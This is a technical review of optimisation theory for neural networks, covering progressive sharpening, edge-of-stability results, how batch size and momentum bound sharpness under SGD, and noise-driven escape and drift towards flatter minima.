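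Yoo, Song and Yun (2025) account for larger rises in *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example*. They study linear networks with one neuron per layer and any dataset, and define the difficulty of the dataset as

Q = Σ dᵢ²/σᵢ²

where σᵢ measures how much the inputs vary in their i-th principal direction, and dᵢ is the part of the labels that the network must fit using that direction. Q is large when the labels depend on directions in which the inputs barely vary, because the network then needs large weights. For two layers that start out balanced, training on N examples in infinitesimal steps ends at a sharpness of at least

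(1/N)(σ₁²√Q + d₁²/√Q)

The upper bound is the same, except that the sum of all the dᵢ² replaces d₁². The surface ½(ab − 1)² is the case with a single example. All these quantities then equal 1, so both bounds give 2, which is the sharpness at (1, 1). If the lower bound exceeds 2/η, training at learning rate η can't follow the infinitesimal-step path to its end without the sharpness crossing that threshold.

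Q increases with the number of examples in the image and speech datasets that Yoo and colleagues tested, which fits the stronger sharpening that Cohen and colleagues saw on larger datasets. Q also helped predict sharpening in larger, nonlinear networks, although the bounds apply only to the linear model.

Other proofs cover less of the training run or a narrower set of starting weights. *Analyzing Sharpness along GD Trajectory* (2022) shows that sharpness grows in a two-layer linear network until the loss falls to order 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. As Yoo and colleagues point out, this doesn't determine the final sharpness. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves that the sharpness of a very small nonlinear classifier rises at every step for a chosen number of steps and ends up above 2/η, provided the starting weights fall within a narrow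 range that depends on the number of steps. Sharpness rises in this model because some examples move closer to the boundary between the classes, where the logistic loss curves most.

No one has yet proved that full-batch training of realistic networks ends at sharp minima. The 2026 survey *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* lists a quantitative explanation of progressive sharpening in nonlinear networks as an open problem.

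Progressive sharpening is also not universal. Cohen and colleagues found less of it in shallow networks, in wider networks and on easy tasks, though Yoo and colleagues saw no clear trend with width when using the squared loss. In infinitely wide networks with a certain scaling of the weights, the Hessian does not change during training, so sharpness cannot rise. The most important exception is with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Sharpness typically drops at the end of training with this loss, because its curvature becomes small once the network classifies the examples confidently. A network trained for long enough can therefore spend most of the run at the cap and still finish well below it.

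### Large learning rates near a manifold of minima

Other theorems describe where a large learning rate takes weights that start near the minima. They do not need progressive sharpening, because the sharpness at the start is already close to the cap or above it.

In *Product-Stability*, Gan considers losses of the form l(ab), with a start slightly above the cap and close to the curve of minima. The result depends on the sign of

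3(l‴)² − l″l⁗

where the primes denote derivatives of l at its minimum. If this quantity is positive and η is small enough, training converges and the final sharpness is 2/η minus a term proportional to η. Binary cross-entropy meets the condition at its minimum. (Here that minimum is at a finite point, so the late drop in sharpness does not arise.) For the squared loss the quantity is exactly zero, which fits the run from (2, 0.51) that ended well below the cap.

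The squared loss can still lead to the cap under other conditions. Kreisler and colleagues track the sharpness of the minimum that infinitesimal steps would reach. If it has fallen to (2 − δ)/η, with δ at most 0.4, and the loss is then at most δ²/200, the final sharpness is at least (1 − δ) · 2/η. This guarantee did not apply to the run from (2, 0.51), where the loss at the crossing was about 0.24 and the limit was about 0.0001. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) had earlier proved that the sharpness converges to just below 2/η for one simple function. According to Kreisler and colleagues, that proof covers only learning rates below 10⁻¹².

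Two results from 2026 apply to losses with many weights. The first, from Gan's *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026), concerns a minimum whose sharpness is exactly 2/η, where the quadratic approximation predicts neither growth nor decay. Gan assumes that the top eigenvalue is unique, that the loss curves upwards in every direction off the manifold of minima, and that sharpness changes along the manifold at that point. Gan also assumes that the first Lyapunov coefficient, which combines third and fourth derivatives of the loss, is positive. A positive coefficient means that a slightly excessive learning rate produces a steady oscillation between two points instead of runaway growth. Under these conditions, gradient descent from any nearby start converges to the manifold, even from places where the sharpness is above 2/η. During the oscillation,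 the weights drift towards lower sharpness.

On the surface ½(ab − 1)², the theorem's conditions hold at every minimum except (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where sharpness does not change to first order along the curve of minima. The theorem does not give the size of the neighbourhood it covers. Gan says the cause of progressive sharpening is unresolved.

MacDonald and Vidal (2026) look at the flattest part of the manifold in *Dynamics of Gradient Descent with Large Step Size*. Their theorems cover squared-error problems with any number of outputs. They require the minima to form a smooth manifold and sharpness to rise in a bowl shape around its flattest part, along with some technical conditions. Write λ* for the sharpness of the flattest minima. The outcome then depends on the learning rate:

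| Learning rate | Result when training starts close to the flattest minima | On ½(ab − 1)², where λ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2/λ* | Fast convergence to a minimum, usually not one of the flattest | η below 1 |
| Exactly 2/λ* | Slow convergence to one of the flattest minima | η = 1 |
| Slightly above 2/λ* | Permanent oscillation between two points on either side of a flattest minimum | η slightly above 1 |

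In the middle case the distance shrinks as 1/√t, where t is the number of steps, so getting ten times closer takes a hundred times as many steps. MacDonald and Vidal prove that deep matrix factorisation, in effect training a linear network to reproduce a fixed matrix, meets their conditions if no layer is narrower than the output and the matrix satisfies mild requirements. They do not think their theorems explain progressive sharpening or the edge of stability, except at the very end of training.

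In all these results near the manifold, a large learning rate moves the weights towards flatter minima, though sometimes only until sharpness falls to the cap. Step sizes that adapt during training can reduce sharpness further, but Galli, Fox and colleagues (2026) found in *Flatland* that the flattest points they reached were saddle points, not minima.

### Question (a) without noise

Taken literally, the claim that full-batch training ends at sharp minima is false, because training that starts at (½, ½) reaches the flattest minimum on the surface at every small learning rate. A more defensible claim is that full-batch training tends to increase sharpness up to a limit set by the learning rate. The limit has a short proof, and the theorem of Damian and colleagues explains how training can stay near it. The rise towards the limit has been proved only in very small or linear models, often with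 specially chosen starting weights. For the networks that people actually train, the evidence is experimental, but it is strong and covers many architectures.

If the learning rate sets the cap, a large-batch run like those in the 2016 experiments can become very sharp with a small learning rate, but less sharp with a larger one. The exact value 2/η does not apply to those experiments, however, because they used Adam, whose stability depends on a rescaled Hessian and not on λmax itself.

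## Can it be proved that larger batches allow sharper minima?

With the full batch, gradient descent can settle at a minimum only if λmax ≤ 2/η. With smaller batches, that condition is not enough, because each batch has its own loss surface, and some of these surfaces curve more steeply near the minimum than the average. If they curve steeply enough, steps on those batches overshoot, and SGD can leave a minimum where full-batch training would have stayed.

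### One weight and many examples

Wu, Ma and E (2018), in *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*, illustrate this with two training examples and a single weight x. The training loss has minima at x = 0 and x = 1, both with a curvature of 2. Each example's own loss also has a curvature of 2 at x = 0, but at x = 1 the two curvatures are 0.2 and 3.8. With η = 0.7, a full-batch step multiplies a small error by −0.4 at either minimum, so both are stable. SGD with a batch of one multiplies the error at x = 1 by 0.86 or −1.66, depending on the example it draws, and the squared error grows by 75% per step on average. In their runs, SGD that started near x = 1 always escaped to x = 0.

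The same calculation works for any number of examples. Suppose example i has the loss ½aᵢx², and let h be the mean of the curvatures aᵢ and Var their variance. A batch with mean curvature h_B multiplies x by 1 − ηh_B, so the squared distance from the minimum changes on average by the factor

E[(1 − ηh_B)²] = (1 − ηh)² + η² · p · Var, where p = (n − B)/(B(n − 1))

Here p · Var is the variance of h_B when SGD draws the batch without replacement. The factor is at most 1 if

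η ≤ η* = 2h/(h² + p · Var)

With the full batch, p = 0 and the threshold is the usual 2/h. Smaller batches make p larger, which lowers the threshold unless all the examples have the same curvature.

Suppose that 1% of 50,000 examples have a curvature of 100 and the rest have none. Then h = 1 and Var = 99.

| Batch size | p | Threshold η* | Highest stable sharpness at η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 2 |
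| 32 | 0.031 | 0.49 | 49 |
| 256 | 0.0039 | 1.44 | 144 |
| 5,000 | 0.00018 | 1.96 | 196 |
| 50,000 | 0 | 2 | 200 |

For the last column, all the curvatures are multiplied by a common factor until the minimum is only just stable. A batch of 32 allows about a quarter of the sharpness the full batch allows. Most batches of 32 contain no sharp examples, but 23% contain one, which gives the batch a curvature of 3.1, and about 4% contain two or more. A batch of 5,000 contains about 50 sharp examples, give or take 7, so its curvature stays close to 1.

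This kind of stability concerns the mean squared distance, which a few extreme runs can dominate. In the example with B = 32 and η = 0.55, the mean grows by 14% per step, yet a typical run converges. Some theorists therefore study the weaker requirement of stability in probability. Mulayoff and Michaeli (2023) point out in *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD* that this theory predicts that SGD can converge far beyond the full-batch threshold, which did not happen in extensive experiments.

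### From a sufficient condition to the exact threshold

For networks with many weights, Wu, Ma and E proved that a minimum is stable if

λmax[(I − ηH)² + η² · p · Σ] ≤ 1

where I is the identity matrix and Σ is the average of the squared Hessians of the single examples minus the square of the full Hessian H. From this they derived two simpler limits. One is the usual λmax ≤ 2/η. The other applies to what they call non-uniformity, the square root of the largest eigenvalue of Σ, which must be at most about √B/η when the batch is a small part of the data. Only the second limit depends on the batch size. By itself, then, a smaller batch excludes minima where the examples differ greatly in curvature, and a sharp minimum could still be stable if all the examples agreed. In the networks that Wu, Ma and E trained, however, sharpness and non-uniformity were roughly proportional. That would explain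 why their small-batch solutions were flatter, but the proportionality is an observation and not part of the theory.

They also tested the limits by switching the batch size at a minimum. Full-batch training at η = 0.1 on 1,200 images of clothing, 200 of them with random labels, reached a minimum with a non-uniformity of 51.7 and a sharpness of 19.9, just under the full-batch cap of 20. The limit on non-uniformity is 10 for a batch of 1, 20 for a batch of 4 and about 100 for a batch of 100. When training continued from this minimum at the same learning rate, the runs with batches of 1 and 4 escaped, and the run with batches of 100 stayed.

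Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, replaced the sufficient condition with one that is also necessary, and extended it from the mean square to all higher moments. Their condition is hard to check because doing so means solving an optimisation problem over matrices or larger arrays. But it implies explicit bounds on the derivative of the network's output with respect to any one weight. At a minimum that is stable for the k-th moment, the 2k-th power of this derivative, averaged over the training examples, is at most 2ᵏBᵏ⁻¹/ηᵏ. For k = 1 the bound is 2/η, whatever the batch size B. For k = 2 it is 4B/η², so the bound first depends on batch size at the fourth power, whose average is sensitive to how unevenly the examples contribute.

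Mulayoff and Michaeli then found an explicit threshold. They followed the matrix of expected products of the weights' displacements from the minimum, which each SGD step transforms linearly. The difficulty is that only some matrices can describe real displacements, so Ma and Ying had to search under a constraint. Mulayoff and Michaeli proved that the fastest-growing matrix always satisfies this constraint, which reduces the search to an ordinary eigenvalue problem. The result is

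η* = 2/λmax(C⁺D), with D = (1 − p) · H⊗H + p · (average of Hᵢ⊗Hᵢ)

where Hᵢ is the Hessian of example i, ⊗ is the Kronecker product (which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other), and C⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of a matrix C built from H. With one weight, this is the formula above.

The theorem covers minima where the network fits every example perfectly and no example's loss curves downwards. The same threshold applies if the fit is imperfect, but the weights then fluctuate around the minimum instead of converging, and they can drift along its flat directions.

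Mulayoff and Michaeli also proved that η* never falls as B grows. So at a fixed learning rate, any such minimum that is stable for a small batch is also stable for a larger one. In this local sense, larger batches provably allow sharper minima. The theorem does not imply that large-batch training will reach the minima that are stable only for larger batches. Whether it does depends on progressive sharpening, which has been proved only in simple models.

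Their next result describes the effect of batch size without matrices. SGD with batch size B has the same threshold as a process that takes a single-example step with probability p and a full-batch step otherwise. With one weight, a single-example step multiplies the squared distance on average by (1 − ηh)² + η²Var, and a full-batch step multiplies it by (1 − ηh)², so the mixture gives (1 − ηh)² + pη²Var, as before. Since p is close to 1/B when n is large, SGD with a batch of 32 is as stable as full-batch descent with roughly one step in 32 replaced by a single-example step.

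Mulayoff and Michaeli conclude that, in terms of stability, even moderate batches behave much like the full batch. They tested this on small networks with one hidden layer, trained on part of MNIST with the squared loss. Large starting weights and a gradually rising learning rate η forced the runs out of unstable regions until they reached a minimum that was only just stable. The final sharpness was almost exactly 2/η with batches of 32 or more, and well below 2/η with small batches. For batches of 1 and 2, a lower bound on λmax(C⁺D) matched 2/η over a wide range of learning rates, as the theory predicts for runs that end at the stability threshold.

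What counts as a moderate batch depends on how much the examples differ. In the one-weight case, a batch of about (Var/h²)(1 − ε)/ε brings η* within a fraction ε of the full-batch threshold. In the case where 1% of the examples are sharp, getting within 10% takes a batch of about 891. For real networks, the one-weight formula for η* gives an upper limit on the true threshold if h is λmax and Var is the variance of the examples' curvatures along the steepest direction. A few examples with extreme curvature in that direction can therefore make a batch of several hundred behave quite differently from the full batch.

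### A limit on total curvature

The exact threshold requires the Hessian of every example. Wu, Wang and Su (2022), in *The alignment property of SGD noise*, proved a simpler bound on the Frobenius norm ‖H‖_F, which is the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. For a network that fits all its examples under the squared loss, a minimum can be stable only if

‖H‖_F ≤ (1/η)√(B/μ₀)

The number μ₀ is a lower limit on how strongly the gradient noise concentrates in steep directions, relative to the current loss. The proof uses only the loss that the noise adds, which makes the expected loss after one step at least μ₀η²‖H‖_F²/B times its previous value. If this factor is above 1, the loss grows exponentially and SGD leaves the minimum. This growth depends on the noise increasing with the loss. Wu, Wang and Su show that if the minimum is stable under full-batch gradient descent, noise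 of bounded size raises the expected loss at most linearly with time.

They proved that the alignment is at least 1 for linear networks with normally distributed inputs and unlimited data. In a convolutional network, it fell only from about 1.05 to 1.0 as the number of weights grew more than a hundredfold. For comparison, the full-batch condition implies only ‖H‖_F ≤ 2√d/η for a network with d weights, which is very loose when d is in the millions.

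With μ₀ = 1, the bound mainly limits how many directions can be steep at once. If k eigenvalues all equal 2/η, then k can be at most B/4, which is 32 for a batch of 128. The bound keeps λmax below 2/η only for batches smaller than 4. Stronger alignment raises this threshold. In the case with 1% sharp examples, the alignment is 99, and the bound keeps λmax below 2/η for batches of up to about 395.

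Wu, Wang and Su trained standard image networks of up to 110 layers on the full CIFAR-10 dataset with full-batch descent, then switched to SGD near a minimum, keeping the learning rate the same. The loss rose exponentially, as predicted. The bound was closer to the measured norm for smaller batches, which makes sense because the proof ignores the instability that comes from the full-batch gradient.

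### Batch sharpness

These theorems describe weights that are already close to a minimum. Most of training takes place elsewhere, and there smaller batches hold λmax at levels below 2/η that have no obvious formula. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, looked for a different quantity that does settle at 2/η. They call it batch sharpness:

batch sharpness = E[g_Bᵀ H_B g_B] / E[‖g_B‖²]

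where g_B and H_B are the gradient and Hessian of a batch's own loss, and E averages over batches. It is the curvature that SGD meets on the surface it is currently descending, in the direction of its step. A step of −ηg_B changes the loss on that batch by about −η‖g_B‖² + ½η²g_BᵀH_Bg_B. The average change is negative only if batch sharpness is below 2/η.

Andreyev and Beneventano trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a 14-layer residual network (with shortcut connections between layers) on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with the squared loss. Batch sharpness rose and then hovered near 2/η at every batch size. Once it levelled off, λmax stopped rising too, and it stopped at a lower level for smaller batches.

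However, a quantity can also be near 2/η simply because the training loss is neither rising nor falling on average. The loss removed by the gradient then balances the loss added by the noise, which makes another ratio, E[g_BᵀHg_B]/‖∇L‖², about 2/η even when the weights are only jittering in a flat bowl. To test whether curvature was limiting training, Andreyev and Beneventano changed the settings partway through. When they reduced the batch size, the loss spiked, batch sharpness returned to 2/η, and λmax fell. When they increased the batch size, batch sharpness dropped and progressive sharpening resumed. Changing the batch size does not alter the full-batch loss surface, and λmax was below 2/η before and after the change, so λmax could not have been what limited training.

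The theory behind batch sharpness is weaker than these experiments. Andreyev and Beneventano state a theorem that if batch sharpness exceeds 2/η by more than a constant times η, the average squared batch gradient grows exponentially. The theorem seems to need further conditions, because the one-weight example contradicts it. With B = 32 and η = 0.45, batch sharpness is 4.83 and 2/η is 4.44, yet the average squared batch gradient shrinks by 7% per step. The theorem's margin can't explain the conflict, because multiplying every curvature by 100 and dividing η by 100 makes the margin negligible without changing the behaviour.

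### The gap below 2/η

If batch sharpness settles at 2/η, how far below it does λmax settle? Liao and colleagues derived a formula by adding gradient noise to the self-stabilising cycle that keeps full-batch training near the cap. As before, x is the displacement along the steepest direction, y = λmax − 2/η, α is the strength of progressive sharpening, and β measures how quickly sharpness changes with position. Only the equation for x changes:

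x ← −(1 + ηy)x − ηζ

where ζ is the gradient noise along the steepest direction, with variance σ². The equation for y stays the same, so y can be steady on average only if the mean of x² is still 2α/β. But the noise now adds η²σ² to the mean of x² at every step. To offset this, the factor 1 + ηy must be slightly below 1, so y must be negative on average. Solving for the average of y gives

λmax ≈ 2/η − ηβσ²/(4α)

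Noise helps hold sharpness down, so the oscillation can continue at a lower sharpness. The gap is roughly proportional to 1/B, because σ² is, and it shrinks as progressive sharpening gets stronger.

The derivation keeps the main assumptions of the noise-free theory, including a single unstable direction. It also assumes that the noise is not too large, that the Hessian, the steepest direction, α and β stay fixed while the system is in equilibrium, and that x² and y are nearly uncorrelated. Liao and colleagues prove that real SGD stays close to these equations, but only for about as many steps as the noise-free theorem covers. The formula describes a long-run average, and they assume without proof that the equations reach such an equilibrium.

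They tested the formula on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at η = 0.01, where 2/η is 200.

| Network | λmax, B = 50 | λmax, full batch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 190.8 | 207.8 | 17 |
| Convolutional | about 131 | about 202 | about 71 |

With batches of 1,000, the fully connected network reached 207.4, almost the full-batch value. The convolutional result shows that a batch of 50 can be far from full-batch behaviour, although batches of 32 were close to it in Mulayoff and Michaeli's MNIST experiments.

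For the fully connected network, the difference shrank as B^−1.27, whereas the formula predicts B^−1. Drawing without replacement makes the noise fall slightly faster than 1/B, but at these batch sizes that would only bring the exponent to about −1.07. Liao and colleagues checked how the difference changes with batch size, not its absolute size, because the predicted size depends heavily on how one measures α.

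Two findings by Andreyev and Beneventano fit the formula less well. They plotted the gap against batch size for several networks and found no consistent power law. They also compared SGD at a batch size of 16 with full-batch descent plus artificial noise. Randomly reweighting the training examples, which varies the curvature from step to step as real batches do, kept λmax well below 2/η. Adding Gaussian noise to the gradient did not, even when its variance for each weight matched that of SGD. In the equations of Liao and colleagues, gradient noise alone lowers λmax. In the linear stability theorems, however, variation in curvature lowers the threshold, while independent gradient noise leaves it unchanged. Both mechanisms could operate, but the artificial-noise experiment suggests that variation in curvature matters more in the networks tested.

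### Momentum widens the difference

Practical training usually adds momentum. Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that it affects small and large batches in opposite ways. Let β now stand for the strength of the momentum. Batch sharpness then levels off near

- 2(1 − β)/η with small batches
- 2(1 + β)/η with large batches

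At β = 0.9, the small-batch level is 0.2/η and the large-batch level is 3.8/η, which is 19 times as high. Without momentum, both would be 2/η. Nesterov momentum, a variant that evaluates the gradient at a point further ahead, leaves the small-batch level unchanged but lowers the large-batch level to about 1.36/η, or about 7 times the small-batch level.

The two levels come from how successive gradients add up. Momentum applies each gradient repeatedly, scaled by factors of 1, β, β² and so on. If the sum of these factors sets the step size, the effective learning rate is η/(1 − β), which gives the small-batch level. At the full-batch threshold, the network's weights jump from one side of the valley to the other at every step, so the gradients alternate in sign and partly cancel. The sum becomes 1 − β + β² − … = 1/(1 + β), which gives the large-batch level.

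For a single weight, Andreyev and colleagues derive a threshold that covers both cases:

1/η* = h/(2(1 + β)) + p · Var/(2h(1 − β))

With β = 0 this is the earlier formula. In the example with 1% sharp examples, momentum of 0.9 lowers η* from 0.49 to 0.06 for a batch of 32 and from 1.44 to 0.46 for a batch of 256. It raises η* from 1.96 to 2.84 for a batch of 5,000 and from 2 to 3.8 for the full batch. With momentum, the full-batch threshold is about 60 times the threshold for a batch of 32, compared with 4 times without it.

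The experiments used CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and networks of up to 18 layers. On 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, "small" meant batches of 16 or fewer. A broad transition separated the two levels, and much practical training on CIFAR-10 falls within it. Andreyev and colleagues have not proved that batch sharpness is the limiting quantity under momentum, but changing the settings partway through training produced the same spikes and recoveries as before.

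### When the learning rate changes too

All these comparisons hold η fixed. In practice, engineers often raise the learning rate along with the batch size, which can reverse the result. In the one-weight example without momentum, the highest stable sharpness at η = 0.01 is 49 for a batch of 32 and 144 for a batch of 256. If η grows in proportion to the batch size, to 0.08, the limit for the batch of 256 falls to 18. The same scaling gives η = 1.56 for a batch of 5,000, where the limit is about 1.3.

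Scaling η with B keeps the threshold roughly constant only while the variation between batches dominates, because η* is then close to 2hB/Var. Once the batch is large enough for the average curvature to dominate, η* stops growing, and raising η further requires a flatter minimum. Larger batches therefore allow sharper minima at a given learning rate, but a large-batch run with a high enough learning rate must end at a flatter minimum than a small-batch run with a low one.

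## Does gradient noise drive training towards flatter minima?

The stability thresholds rule out some sharp minima, but many others remain stable. Keskar and colleagues thought that gradient noise affects which of these training reaches, by knocking the weights out of sharp valleys. Noise could carry the weights over a barrier from one valley into another (escape), or move them slowly along a single connected valley towards its flatter parts (drift). The two mechanisms require different mathematical analyses, and evidence for one does not support the other.

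### Escape over a barrier

Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory for Deep Learning Dynamics*, calculated how long SGD takes to escape a minimum. They adapted a method from physics that gives the average time heat takes to shake a particle out of a well. In SGD, gradient noise takes the place of heat. Near a minimum, the covariance of this noise is roughly H/B, where H is the Hessian and B is the batch size, so the noise is strongest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply.

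In a direction with curvature h, the noise has variance h/B, and the slope pulls the weights back with a strength proportional to h. When these balance, the weights are spread around the minimum with variance η/(2B). The curvature cancels out, so the spread is the same in sharp and flat valleys. But for a given depth, a sharp valley is narrower. A rim ΔL above the bottom is √(2ΔL/h) away, or √(4BΔL/(ηh)) standard deviations. The time the weights take to reach the rim grows roughly as the exponential of half the square of that number of standard deviations, or exp(2BΔL/(ηh)).

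The full formula also includes the saddle point, which is the lowest pass out of the valley:

τ = (2π/k) · exp[(2BΔL/η) · (s/h + (1 − s)/k)]

Here k is the size of the downward curvature at the pass, and s is the fraction of the climb over which the valley's curvature sets the noise. The time τ is the number of steps multiplied by η. The table gives the average number of steps to escape when ΔL = 0.1, η = 0.1, k = 10 and s = ½.

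| Batch size | Flatter valley (h = 5) | Sharper valley (h = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 93,000 | 3,800 |
| 64 | 1.4 billion | 2.3 million |
| 128 | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 8 × 10¹¹ |

With a batch of 32, SGD leaves the sharper valley 25 times as fast as the flatter one. Doubling the batch size makes escape from the sharper valley 600 times slower. If the noise were equally strong in all directions, h would not appear in the exponent, and curvature would have a much weaker effect.

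Surprisingly, the formula implies that the preference for flat valleys gets stronger as the batch grows. If SGD had enough time to move back and forth between these two valleys, it would spend 96% of its time in the flatter one with a batch of 32, and 99.8% with a batch of 64. On this account, large-batch training ends in sharp valleys because no realistic run is long enough for SGD to leave them.

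The calculation assumes that barriers separate the valleys, that the noise is weak enough to make escapes rare, and that the steps are small enough to treat training as continuous. The last assumption leads it to underestimate the escape rate. Liu, Ziyin and Ueda (2021), in *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derived a version for discrete steps, in which s/h is multiplied by 1 − ηh/2. That factor reaches zero at the full-batch stability threshold. In the table's case with h = 10 and B = 32, their formula gives an escape rate about seven times higher. The formula matched the trend in their simulations only after they rescaled it by a constant.

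The assumption about the noise is less reliable. Xie and colleagues found a close match between the noise covariance and H/B in a small network trained on MNIST. But if a network fits every example exactly under the squared loss, each example's gradient is zero. The noise then vanishes but the curvature does not, so SGD can't escape unless the minimum is unstable.

Xie and colleagues tested the formula on an artificial function with real barriers, where it worked well, and on small networks trained on tabular data. For the networks, they started from trained weights and counted the steps until some weight had moved by more than 0.05. The logarithm of the escape rate changed linearly with B, 1/η and 1/h, as predicted. However, a weight can move that far without crossing a barrier, so the network experiments measure how quickly the weights move, not whether they cross into another valley.

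### Are there barriers to cross?

In large networks, minima typically form connected manifolds. Xie and colleagues cite Draxler and colleagues (2018), who found paths between minima along which the loss hardly rises. If such a path leads away from a sharp minimum, the time needed to climb over a barrier may not matter.

Xie and colleagues reply that SGD hardly moves along these paths, because noise proportional to the Hessian vanishes in flat directions. This is a good argument against random movement along the paths, but it does not rule out steady drift. Such drift comes from changes in curvature along a valley, which their quadratic approximation ignores.

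Yang, Zhang and colleagues (*Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, 2026) looked for escapes from valleys during training. They trained a small network on MNIST with SGD in batches of 50, then continued from many points along the run with full-batch gradient descent. Full-batch gradient descent has no gradient noise, so each continuation should settle in the valley that SGD occupied when it branched off. Continuations that branched off later reached flatter solutions with lower test loss. Those that branched off after a certain point, which the researchers call freezing, all misclassified nearly the same test images.

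They repeated this with learning rates from 0.002 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 10 to 500. When η/B was larger, freezing came later, measured in steps multiplied by η, and the final solutions were flatter. They explain that barriers grow during training until the weights can no longer cross them, and that stronger noise lets the weights keep crossing for longer. In their two-valley model, stronger noise weakens the preference for flat valleys at any fixed stage of training, but the delay in freezing has a larger effect.

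The experiment is a finer version of the 2016 warm-start test, and it gives good evidence that noise early in training affects the final flatness. The evidence that SGD escapes sharp minima is weaker. Yang and colleagues found barriers between final solutions along the paths they checked, but another path without a barrier could still connect those solutions. Later continuations would also have been flatter if SGD had instead drifted along a connected valley.

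### The penalty on batch gradients

Drift comes from the finite size of the steps. In *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021) compared an epoch of SGD with a smooth path on which the gradient is updated continuously.

Suppose the epoch has m batches, with gradients g₁ to g_m and Hessians H₁ to H_m at the starting weights. A step on batch k changes the gradient that each later batch j will have. To second order in η, these changes move the weights by η² Σ Hⱼgₖ, summed over all pairs in which k comes before j. Averaged over all orders of the batches, each ordered pair of different batches counts half the time. A smooth path has the same terms, plus a term for each batch paired with itself, because the batch's gradient would also change during its own step. SGD lacks these terms. The difference is −½η² Σ Hⱼgⱼ, which equals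 −¼η² times the gradient of Σ‖gⱼ‖². On average, SGD therefore follows a smooth path on a modified loss:

L + (η/4) · E‖g_B‖²

As before, g_B is the gradient of one batch. The penalty splits into two parts:

(η/4)‖∇L‖² + (η/4) · E‖g_B − ∇L‖²

The full-gradient term doesn't depend on batch size and is zero at every minimum, so it doesn't bias full-batch training towards any particular minimum. The noise term can differ between minima, and it is proportional to η/B, the ratio of learning rate to batch size, when the batch is a small part of the training set.

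The connection to flatness appears if the network's remaining errors are random. With the squared loss and a single output, each example's gradient is its error multiplied by the gradient of the network's output. If the errors have mean zero and variance σ² and do not depend on the inputs, the noise term is

(ησ²/4B) × the Hessian trace

So the penalty favours minima with a low trace. But if the network fits every example exactly, σ² is zero and the preference disappears.

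This derivation describes the average over many orders of the batches, not a single run. It also assumes that ηn/B is small, but with 50,000 examples, batches of 128 and η = 0.1, it is about 39. Smith and colleagues call the approximation extreme. However, they found that adding the penalty to the loss explicitly can improve test accuracy at small learning rates, which suggests that the penalty is useful even if the formula is inaccurate at practical settings.

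### Drift under label noise

To keep the noise from vanishing, theorists study label-noise SGD, which adds fresh random noise to the labels at every step. On the surface ½(ab − 1)², this means replacing the target 1 with 1 + ε, where ε is σ or −σ with equal probability. Each step then multiplies a² − b² by

1 − η²(ab − 1 − ε)²

Once ab = 1, a² − b² stops shrinking unless there is label noise, which keeps reducing it by a fraction of about η²σ² per step until the weights fluctuate around (1, 1) or (−1, −1), the flattest minima. Starting from (4, ¼) with η = 0.01 and σ = 0.5, the sharpness falls from 16 to just under 3 in about 80,000 steps.

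In an early theorem about this drift, Blanc and colleagues (2020) proved that label-noise SGD leaves a zero-loss solution unless the trace there is already stationary along the manifold, as Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) report in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*. The proof covers movement of the weights over a distance of only about η^0.4, which is too short to change the network's predictions.

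Damian, Ma and Lee extended the result to long distances. They prove that label-noise SGD passes close to a stationary point of L + (ησ²/B)·R, where R adds up

−(1/2η) · log(1 − ηλᵢ/2)

over the Hessian eigenvalues λᵢ. For small η, R is a quarter of the trace. At larger learning rates it penalises the biggest eigenvalues more heavily, and it grows without limit as they approach 2/η. At η = 0.1, an eigenvalue of 1 contributes 0.26 to R, close to a quarter of its value, but an eigenvalue of 19 contributes 15.

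The theorem requires a smooth network, training to start near zero loss, a learning rate safely below the full-batch threshold, and a loss that is not too flat just off the manifold. Under the strongest form of the last condition in the paper, the number of steps is of order (1/η)(B/(ησ²))^1.5, apart from logarithmic factors. A stationary point may not be the flattest minimum, and the theorem does not guarantee that the weights stay near it.

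*What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) studies the limit of very small steps. It proved that label-noise SGD in this limit follows a smooth path along the manifold that descends the Hessian trace, according to *The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization* (2023). The penalty has strength ησ²/B and each step multiplies its gradient by η, so moving a fixed distance takes on the order of B/(η²σ²) steps. Halving the learning rate therefore requires four times as many steps. *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* (2024) proves that, for some networks and under conditions on the activation function, the drift reaches the lowest trace on the whole manifold from any starting point.

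These theorems do not apply to ordinary SGD. Damian, Ma and Lee note that if mini-batch SGD without label noise starts at a poor zero-loss solution, it stays there. In the matrix experiments of *The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization*, mini-batch SGD without label noise ended with a much higher test loss than label-noise SGD.

### The ratio η/B

Escape and drift both depend on the ratio of the learning rate η to the batch size B. The exponent in the escape time contains B/η. Drift moves the weights by an amount proportional to η²/B per step, and an epoch over n examples has n/B steps, so the drift per epoch is proportional to (η/B)². Increasing the batch size from 256 to 5,000 at a fixed learning rate therefore cuts the drift per epoch by a factor of about 380. Raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size would restore it, as long as the steps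 remain small enough for the theory to apply.

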